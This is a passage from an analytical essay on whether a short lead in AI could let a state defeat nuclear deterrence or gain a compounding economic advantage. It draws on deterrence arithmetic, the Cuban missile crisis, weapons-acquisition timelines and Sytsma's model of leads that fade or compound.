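| 99% | 10 | 0.004% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 37% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.999% | 0.01 | 99% | 0.003 | 99.7% |

Real warheads tend to survive in groups. A single submarine can carry as many as 200, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told 80,000 Hours. If a country keeps 1,000 warheads on five submarines and the attacker has a 95% chance of sinking each, the average number of surviving warheads is still 50, but there is now a 77% chance that none survives and a 23% chance that at least 200 do.

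The formula doesn't specify how many surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack. Winter-Levy described two schools of thought. Most academics hold that anything short of near-total success is pointless, because even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would devastate the United States. The "damage limitation" school, which has long shaped American policy, sees a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him, found it plausible that a country might accept the risk of a five-weapon attack but not a 300-weapon one. On the damage-limitation view, there is less of a sharp threshold, because every improvement in e makes the attacker's threats more credible. Winter-Levy thinks what counts as "unacceptable damage" is a political question that depends on the stakes and the leaders involved.

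### American superiority in 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is the usual test of whether a large numerical lead matters once both sides can retaliate. In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba and demanded their removal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Cuban Missile Crisis* estimates that the United States had some 3,500 nuclear weapons ready to use and the Soviet Union perhaps 300 to 500, a ratio of between 7 and 12. *U.S.-USSR Strategic Forces, 1962*, a summary that draws on Raymond Garthoff and on Robert McNamara, then defense secretary, counts over 6,000 American warheads and about 300 Soviet ones, a ratio of about 20.

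According to the same summary, the missiles in Cuba would in theory have let a Soviet first strike destroy 80–85% of America's strategic weapons. By its count, 900 to 1,200 warheads would have survived, more than enough to destroy the Soviet Union. An American strike that destroyed 85% of the 300 Soviet warheads would have left 45. The Soviet Union was much closer to losing its ability to retaliate because it had only 300 warheads, and it would have been just as close if the United States had needed only 1,000 warheads to destroy 85% of them.

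Superiority theorists point out that the Soviet Union backed down. They make similar claims about the Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969, the Yom Kippur War of 1973 and the Kargil crisis between India and Pakistan. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) rejects the inference, arguing that preventing a catastrophe and extracting political concessions are different tasks, and that these theorists wrongly expect weapons built for one to work for the other.

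*At the Brink of Nuclear War* (2021) traces the reasoning of President Kennedy's main advisers during the Cuban missile crisis and finds that the feasibility of Soviet nuclear retaliation was a crucial predictor of American decisions. *Influence of nuclear weapons in the Cuban missile crisis* considers whether American superiority played no role, a deciding role or a balancing one. It concludes that the strategic balance mattered in 1962, but that this reveals little about basic questions of policy.

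The outcome fits both readings, because the Soviet Union gave way, as believers in superiority would expect, and the United States didn't attack, as believers in assured destruction would expect. The Soviet retreat may also have had little to do with the number of warheads, since the United States had much stronger conventional forces around Cuba and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. But the crisis is good evidence that a ratio of 20 wasn't decisive. In the ratio form with m = 1, a side with that advantage should win 95% of the time, yet American leaders still worried about the few warheads that might get through.

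North Korea is a more extreme case. Winter-Levy puts the combined economic advantage of the United States and South Korea over North Korea at 1,000 to 1, yet they have had little success coercing it on anything it cares about. North Korea was also hard to coerce before it had nuclear weapons, so the weapons can't be the whole explanation. Winter-Levy follows the nuclear theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, who held that the outcome of a dispute between nuclear powers depends on a "balance of nerves", meaning which side cares more and will run the greater risk.

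### The condition in *The Manhattan Trap*

If nuclear weapons can cancel a thousandfold advantage, a lead in AI has to overcome them before it can amount to world domination. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. They think the United States might win an all-out war with China today but won't risk losing a major city to do so.

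They add the condition that superintelligence must bring an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability. If the improvement were gradual, other states could build their own systems and keep up, or attack the project before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman grant both conditions, without arguing that either will hold, to show that people who want to race are in a trap, because stronger evidence that an American project would break deterrence gives China and Russia better reasons to attack its data centres first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is more doubtful that states would start such a war, but says it would be more likely if they could see that a rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion.

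A decisive advantage depends more fundamentally on being able to defeat retaliation than on making a sudden leap in capability. A country could reach the necessary level by small steps, as long as it got there first and had enough time to use its advantage before its rival caught up. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that gradual progress could suffice if nobody interfered, though they think that unlikely.

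### Why near-certainty is hard to reach

Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025), in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, doubt that AI will let anyone meet the condition soon. An attacker can prevent retaliation by destroying the weapons, disabling the networks that carry the order to fire, or shooting down the missiles that survive. It can also combine these methods. If 50 of 1,000 warheads survive and missile defences stop 90% of them, five arrive.

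AI should help to find weapons. It could sift satellite images and intercepted signals much faster than human analysts to locate the lorries that carry Russian and Chinese missiles, and combine faint traces of submarines from many kinds of sensor. But the attacker has to find everything at the same moment, and the owner can respond cheaply, without advanced AI, by using decoys, netting over roads or faster lorries. In open country, doubling a lorry's speed quadruples the area it could reach before a missile arrives, and so roughly quadruples the number of warheads needed to cover that area.

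Missile defence has about 30 minutes to stop warheads that travel at 20 times the speed of sound, surrounded by decoys that cost much less than interceptors. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order them to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The two researchers think hacking command networks is the most plausible way for AI to make a difference here, and the hardest to assess.

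During the Cold War, a big improvement in submarine tracking still fell short. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open ocean. But according to Winter-Levy, it was never good enough to make a disarming strike possible.

Their best argument concerns testing. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than 1% of the time, an engineer needs about 300 consecutive successful trials, or about 3,000 for a failure rate below 0.1%. A country can test its missiles one by one, but it can't rehearse an attack on every submarine, or try out malicious software on the enemy's real network, without risking the war it wants to avoid. Simulations would be only as good as its knowledge of systems the enemy keeps secret. Even if AI solved all the engineering problems, a president would therefore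 have to stake the country on an AI system's report that it had found everything, including whatever the enemy had built to fool it.

That argument applies less to threatening a strike than to launching one. Under the damage-limitation view, a threat becomes more credible if the other side merely believes the attacker could escape most of the damage. The attacker might then use an untested ability to win concessions that it could never safely win by force.

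### A sudden opening or a steady climb

Some writers expect AI to cross the threshold quickly. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), warn of a "strategic monopoly" that would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at one state's mercy, perhaps through a missile shield or weapons nobody has yet imagined. Aschenbrenner, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, thinks the advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents".

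Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede that this could happen, especially if AI research becomes fully automated. Winter-Levy points out that some breakthroughs would be invisible. A country that suddenly became much better at analysing the data it already collects might locate its rival's launchers without the rival knowing. By contrast, filling the ocean with sensors or orbit with interceptors would take years, and everyone could see it happening.

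Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think progress may be too continuous for any single step to be decisive. They cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, as an example of this view. On this account, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Robotics is advancing slowly, so a country with much better AI might still be unable to build weapons fast enough to dominate, at least in the short term.

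Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's point about continuity doesn't by itself rule out a threshold, because continuous progress in AI could still produce an abrupt change in what a country can do. Raising the chance of destroying each warhead from 95% to 99.9% multiplies the odds by about 53, from 19 to 1 to 999 to 1. If those odds doubled about every two months, as the leader's odds on CAISI's test tasks seem to have done, the change would take about a year, with no jump at any point. There is no reason to expect submarine hunting to improve as quickly as test scores, and the argument from numbers of weapons is a good reason to expect slower progress.

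AI could also raise the threshold. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that advanced AI might in some respects make nuclear weapons more likely to survive an attack.

### Fixed and moving thresholds

A fixed threshold stays the same whatever the follower does. The missile accuracy needed to destroy a silo is close to fixed, because the silo can't move and its position is known. Once the leader's missiles are accurate enough to score a direct hit, the follower's progress in AI won't protect the silo. A moving threshold rises as the follower improves, for example when the follower's AI designs quieter submarines or better decoys.

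For a leader that is always six months ahead, it matters a great deal whether the threshold is fixed or moves with the follower's capability. Suppose both sides' capability starts at one unit and doubles every six months, with the follower six months behind. If breaking the deterrent takes 1,000 units, the leader reaches that level just before month 60, and would reach it on the same day if the follower had no AI at all. If it takes four times the follower's capability, the leader never reaches the threshold, because it is always twice as capable as the follower. If it takes 100 units more than the follower has, the leader reaches the threshold in month 46. With a moving threshold, it therefore matters whether the threshold is a ratio or a difference, and how fast capability grows. On the hyperbolic path, the same six-month lead makes the leader four times as capable as the follower two months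 before growth becomes infinite.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives the most concrete reason to think the threshold moves. Pimpale argues that a disarming strike has always been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and measures the expense by the cost-exchange ratio, or how much one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. AI could reverse this by automating the design and paperwork that make military hardware so expensive.

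The next table starts from Pimpale's prices and shows what happens when AI cuts costs for one side or for both. The attacker is the country that wants to launch a first strike and intercept any missiles that survive it.

| Attacker's costs fall by | Retaliator's costs fall by | Price of an interceptor | Price of a missile | Attacker's cost per $1 of missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | $10 million | $1 million | $10 |
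| 10 times | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million | $1 |
| 10 times | 10 times | $1 million | $100,000 | $10 |
| 100 times | Nothing | $100,000 | $1 million | $0.10 |
| 100 times | 10 times | $100,000 | $100,000 | $1 |

If both sides' costs fall equally, the balance between them stays the same. The attacker gains only by being ahead of the retaliator, which is why Pimpale describes the danger as a gap in AI capabilities.

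In Pimpale's example of a reversal, interceptors cost $100,000 and missiles still cost $1 million, which would require the attacker's costs to fall a hundredfold. The same article forecasts a tenfold fall by the mid-2030s, which would only make the two sides' costs equal. Even a tenfold fall looks ambitious, because research and administration make up only about half to two-thirds of spending at the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examines. If AI made all of that free, costs would fall two- or threefold, and production costs would still have to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths for the total to fall tenfold. Pimpale expects some of that further fall, because components are also expensive largely due to research and administration, and expects larger savings in defence, where paperwork and security clearances add to the price.

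A richer attacker can succeed even if it has to spend more than its rival. Winter-Levy says that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, so if both countries spent the same share of their income on this contest, the United States could spend up to $15 for each Russian dollar. By that measure it could already afford to spend $10 on interceptors for each Russian dollar, which suggests that the true ratio is worse than the one in Pimpale's example or that money isn't the only obstacle. Decoys are one likely reason, and Russia is also developing a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop.

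The follower can also keep the threshold high by staying close in AI, for example by stealing the leader's model. It could then make much the same savings as the leader if it had the computing power and engineers to use the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies' security is generally rated at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five means withstanding a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state.

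In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale says that a state would have a decisive strategic advantage if it could disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage. The level of capability a state needs may therefore depend on a country other than its closest rival in AI. China is America's closest rival in AI, but Russia has far more nuclear weapons than China. An American lead over China wouldn't be decisive in Bostrom's sense if Russian submarines could still retaliate.

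## How long it takes to turn capability into power

A country whose AI can design a working missile shield still has to build the shield, test it and train people to run it. A lead in months matters most during this delay, because the rival's AI may be just as good by the time the shield is ready.

Suppose a capability is decisive only while one side has it. The leader reaches the required level first, and the follower reaches it L months later. If the leader needs C months to turn the capability into usable power (the conversion time) and A months to use that power, its lead is decisive only if

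L > C + A.

L is the follower's delay in reaching that level, so it can differ from today's lag. If the leader stopped improving at that level, L would be the catch-up time, which in Gan's main case is twice the six-month lag. L is measured in calendar months, whereas Gan's decisive lead of Δ months is a distance in capability.

Suppose L is six months and the leader's AI learns to find flaws in the software that runs the follower's command networks. The US Defense Department has ordered its staff to integrate new commercial models within 30 days of release, according to Kyle Dotterrer, an Army captain writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point. If integration takes one month, preparing the attack two more and carrying it out another two (the last two figures are invented), the leader needs five months, and the condition holds with a month to spare.

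The condition fails if the same AI designs a new interceptor instead. American weapons programmes take 11 years on average to equip their first units, so the follower would have equally good AI more than ten years before the leader had any interceptors.

Even the software case depends on the armed forces getting the model quickly. The 30 days begin when a company releases its model, and OpenAI released o3 nearly four months after announcing it. If the armed forces had to wait that long, the leader would need nine months and miss the window.

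### From design to a trained unit

The 11-year figure comes from the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for the US Congress. It measures the time from the start of a programme until some units have the weapon and can operate and maintain it. This includes design, testing, early production and the first training, but equipping the rest of the armed forces takes longer. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) collects industry estimates for the factories and data centres that AI itself needs.

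| Step | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Start to first trained units, 43 completed weapons programmes | 11 years on average | GAO |
| The same, 17 unfinished programmes | Over 12 years expected | GAO |
| The Pentagon's rapid route for prototypes and first units | 5 years intended | GAO |
| Linking off-the-shelf products into a system that finds and hits targets | 24 months proposed | GAO |
| Building a chip factory | 2.5 to 6.5 years | Sytsma |
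| Building a data centre | 1.25 to 5.5 years | Sytsma |
| Training an Army officer as an AI specialist, including a first posting | 4 years | Modern War Institute |
| Integrating a new commercial AI model | 30 days intended | Modern War Institute |

Using the weapons can be the shortest step. The 1991 war against Iraq lasted about six weeks, although controlling a country takes much longer.

A delay in one step can be longer than the American lead in AI. Military Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) reports that the MQ-25, an unmanned aircraft for the Navy's carriers, will finish its operational tests 26 months late. Shipyards are up to 55 months behind on the latest Arleigh Burke destroyers. (The 12 years in the article's headline is the average length of a programme, not a delay.) OCX, a software project to control GPS satellites, had taken 13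 years and cost more than $7 billion when a senior Air Force official recommended cancelling it in late 2025.

These are peacetime figures for the Pentagon's most expensive programmes, and a country that expected to dominate the world would presumably move faster. GAO blames much of the delay on the Pentagon's practices, such as fixing a weapon's requirements years in advance. Of 40 programmes that used the rapid route between 2018 and 2025, 18 began with technology that wasn't ready. The F-15EX fighter, which began with mature technology, reached full production within five years.

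### What AI could speed up

Research and administration made up half to two-thirds of spending at the rocket companies Pimpale examined. If those tasks also took up that share of the time needed to field a weapon, and AI made them instantaneous, the average time would fall from 11 years to between 3.7 and 5.5 years. A country with a six-month window would have to field the weapon in four months to leave two for action. It would then have to do everything 33 times faster than average, including building factories and flying test aircraft.

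Simulation could replace some physical tests, but engineers first need an accurate virtual model of the weapon. GAO found that few programmes were developing "digital twins", virtual copies updated with data from the real system. The armed services began rewriting their rules in 2025 to speed up delivery. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published in December 2026, the services' plans still don't fully adopt leading companies' practice of building a basic version and then repeatedly improving it.

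AI should shorten conversion most where the hardware already exists and only the software has to change. But a new model is easier to install at a headquarters than in a weapon. The Cipher Brief points out that the Pentagon can use OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so it can't build them into weapons or sensors, and an enemy would try to cut the connection. Engineers have to adapt a model to a small, low-power computer before it can run on a drone. So the 30-day target is a poor guide to how soon a better model would improve a weapon.

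### When both sides are slow

The argument that a lead of months is militarily meaningless, because armed forces need years to absorb AI, considers only the leader's delay. The follower's armed forces have to absorb the technology too. The leader's lead in usable weapons, or fielded lead, is

L + the follower's conversion time − the leader's conversion time.

The next table shows what happens to a six-month lead in AI. Month 0 is when the leader's AI reaches the required level.

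| Leader's conversion time | Follower's conversion time | Leader ready | Follower ready | Leader's fielded lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | Month 1 | Month 7 | 6 months |
| 60 months | 60 months | Month 60 | Month 66 | 6 months |
| 60 months | 54 months | Month 60 | Month 60 | None |
| 60 months | 48 months | Month 60 | Month 54 | 6 months behind |
| 48 months | 60 months | Month 48 | Month 66 | 18 months |

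If both sides take five years to turn AI capability into weapons, a leader that is six months ahead in AI still gets its weapons six months before the follower. It only needs to act within those six months, so L has to exceed A rather than C + A. This applies when the follower needs new weapons of its own to cancel the advantage. If the follower can cancel it as soon as its AI is good enough, for example by finding and repairing the flaws in its own software, L has to exceed C + A.

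A short lead is unreliable when capability takes a long time to turn into power. If conversion takes 60 months, a follower that needs 10% less time cancels a six-month lead. If it takes 11 years, 5% less time is enough. Suppose each side's conversion time varies independently around the same average, with an invented standard deviation of 12 months. A leader with a six-month advantage in AI would field its weapons first only 64% of the time.

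There are also reasons to think China converts faster. Aaron Estes, a former American defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that a three-month gap can disappear quickly if the other side is better at turning AI into "operational tempo". Dotterrer argues that China's institutions are designed to move commercial technology into its armed forces with few obstacles. This is plausible, but neither gives a Chinese conversion time to compare with GAO's figures.

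A long conversion also gives the follower time to respond. If the leader spends 30 months designing a weapon and 30 months building it, a follower that steals the design as soon as it is finished and builds at the same speed will have the weapon on the same day. The follower could instead spend those five years building decoys and hiding its launchers better, or attack before the leader's weapons are ready. If any of these responses works, the sceptics are right that the lead had no military value.

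The follower may also be slower to turn capability into power because it lacks materials. Dotterrer notes that the physics of nuclear fission has been in textbooks for decades, yet only nine countries have ever built a bomb, because enriched uranium and precision equipment are scarce. Dotterrer thinks AI is different because chips are sold around the world, but that seems overstated while China has far less computing power than the United States. With a fifth of the chips, a country could run only a fifth as many copies of an equally good model.

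### Leads that fade and leads that compound

AI could also make the leader richer, and the leader could spend the extra income on getting further ahead. Sytsma, writing for the American research organisation RAND, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that reinforces itself until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance.

The model compares two blocs and tracks four gaps between them. The technology gap is how much better the leader's AI is, and the deployment gap is how much more work the leader gets from AI across its economy. The hardware gap covers the chips, data centres and energy needed to run AI, and the capital gap covers other machinery and buildings. Each gap is a difference between logarithms, so it represents a ratio. The model combines them into

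income gap = 0.3 × capital gap + 0.7 × (technology gap + deployment gap).

If the leader has twice the follower's capital, technology and deployment, its income per person is about 3.2 times the follower's (2^1.7).

Hardware affects income indirectly, by limiting deployment. When hardware is plentiful, the technology gap T and the deployment gap D change according to

dT/dt = λ₁T + βD

dD/dt = ρT + λ₂D.

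If λ₁ and λ₂ are negative, each gap tends to close by itself as the follower imitates the leader. β measures how much wider use improves the leader's AI, and ρ measures how much better AI widens its use. The lead fades if

λ₁ + λ₂ < 0 and λ₁λ₂ > βρ.

Otherwise the lead compounds. Suppose the leader is ahead by a factor of 1.5 in both technology and deployment, and λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2 a year. After seven years, each lead will have shrunk to a factor of about 1.2 if β and ρ are 0.1, or grown to about 2.25 if they are 0.3.

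Even without feedback from deployment, a lead can compound if λ₁ is positive, which means that better AI speeds up AI research enough for the technology gap to widen by itself. When hardware is scarce, a lead can also compound if the leader spends its extra income on hardware, which lets it use more AI, learn more from that use and earn still more.

Because the gaps are ratios, a lead that widens only in absolute terms doesn't count as compounding.

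Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing the parameters at random from wide ranges. λ₁ ranged from −0.30 to 0.50, λ₂ from −0.36 to −0.09, and β and ρ from 0 to 1. The leader began with a head start of 3 to 24 months. Here a head start means a period in which outside advantages widen the leader's gaps by a factor of up to 2.7 a year, rather than a time lead. Capital adjusted quickly to changes in productivity in half the runs and slowly in the other half.

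| Head start | Lead fades (fast capital) | 100-fold income gap (fast capital) | Lead fades (slow capital) | 100-fold income gap (slow capital) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 46% | 24% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 53% | 22% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 57% | 20% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 62% | 20% | 58% |

In the remaining runs, the lead compounded but the income gap stayed below 100-fold, and the leader was on average only 30% richer after 20 years.

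Whether the lead faded depended on the feedbacks, and the length of the head start made almost no difference. A longer head start only made an extreme gap more likely within 20 years. In this model, the size of an initial lead therefore doesn't make it decisive, whether we measure it in months or as a ratio.

Even where extreme gaps developed, they took years. Sytsma's article *Decisive Economic Advantage* gives a median time to a 100-fold gap of about ten years when λ₁ is positive and 14.5 years when it isn't. The fastest runs took about three years. A leader only a few months ahead would therefore need the feedbacks to keep working long after the follower had reached the leader's original level of AI.

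The percentages in the table depend on the parameter ranges Sytsma chose, so they shouldn't be read as probabilities. Five-eighths of the range for λ₁ is positive, and any positive value makes the lead compound wherever the other parameters fall in their ranges, so about 62% of the runs were bound to compound. λ₁ was also positive in 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap. Its upper limit of 0.5 rests on the assumption, among others, that a quarter of the leader's gain in research speed never spreads to the follower. Sytsma acknowledges that β and ρ have no empirical basis.

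The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers in every task and stays under human control. It holds the feedbacks constant, so a compounding gap grows forever. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, some of these gaps would level off at a large size. The model doesn't include allies, third countries or armed forces, and it doesn't specify how income becomes military or political power. Even a 100-fold gap wouldn't guarantee dominance over a nuclear power, as the standoff with North Korea shows.

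### Making a temporary lead permanent

A temporary advantage becomes permanent only if the leader can use it to stop the follower's progress completely and for good. Suppose the leader has reached the limit of what better software can achieve, and the follower needs six more months to get there. The follower still catches up in 12 months if the leader halves its speed, and in five years if the leader cuts its speed by 90%. A leader that is still improving can stay ahead by slowing the follower enough, but only while the restrictions last.

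Sytsma tested restrictions in the opposite direction, imposed by the follower to hold back the leader. The strongest package slowed the leader's research and limited its hardware and what it learned from using AI. When these restrictions began after the leader was five times richer than the follower, they prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the runs where λ₁ was negative but only 12% of those where λ₁ was positive. Starting earlier generally worked better. A leader with more money and more control over supplies should find it easier to impose such restrictions on a follower, though Sytsma didn't test this.

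In the window condition, A therefore has to include the time it takes to stop the follower, and stopping the follower may be much harder than winning a battle. The United States didn't stop the Soviet bomb programme during its four-year nuclear monopoly. Control over nuclear materials has since kept most countries from building a bomb, but it didn't preserve that monopoly.

Chips are the nearest equivalent for AI, and American politics partly determines whether they are restricted. In December 2025, the White House allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. The US government later cleared about ten companies to buy them, but The Cipher Brief reported that none had received any because Beijing was steering the companies towards Chinese chips. If China can make enough good chips itself, American restrictions will stop working. New factories take years to build, so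 restrictions could still remain effective throughout a short window.

The leader could also use its advantage to negotiate. In May 2026, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that China was willing to hold serious talks about AI because the United States was ahead. He announced a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors, but it wouldn't slow China's own research. An agreement to stop that research would probably also have to limit new chips, because a follower that kept installing them during a pause could catch up faster if it broke the agreement.
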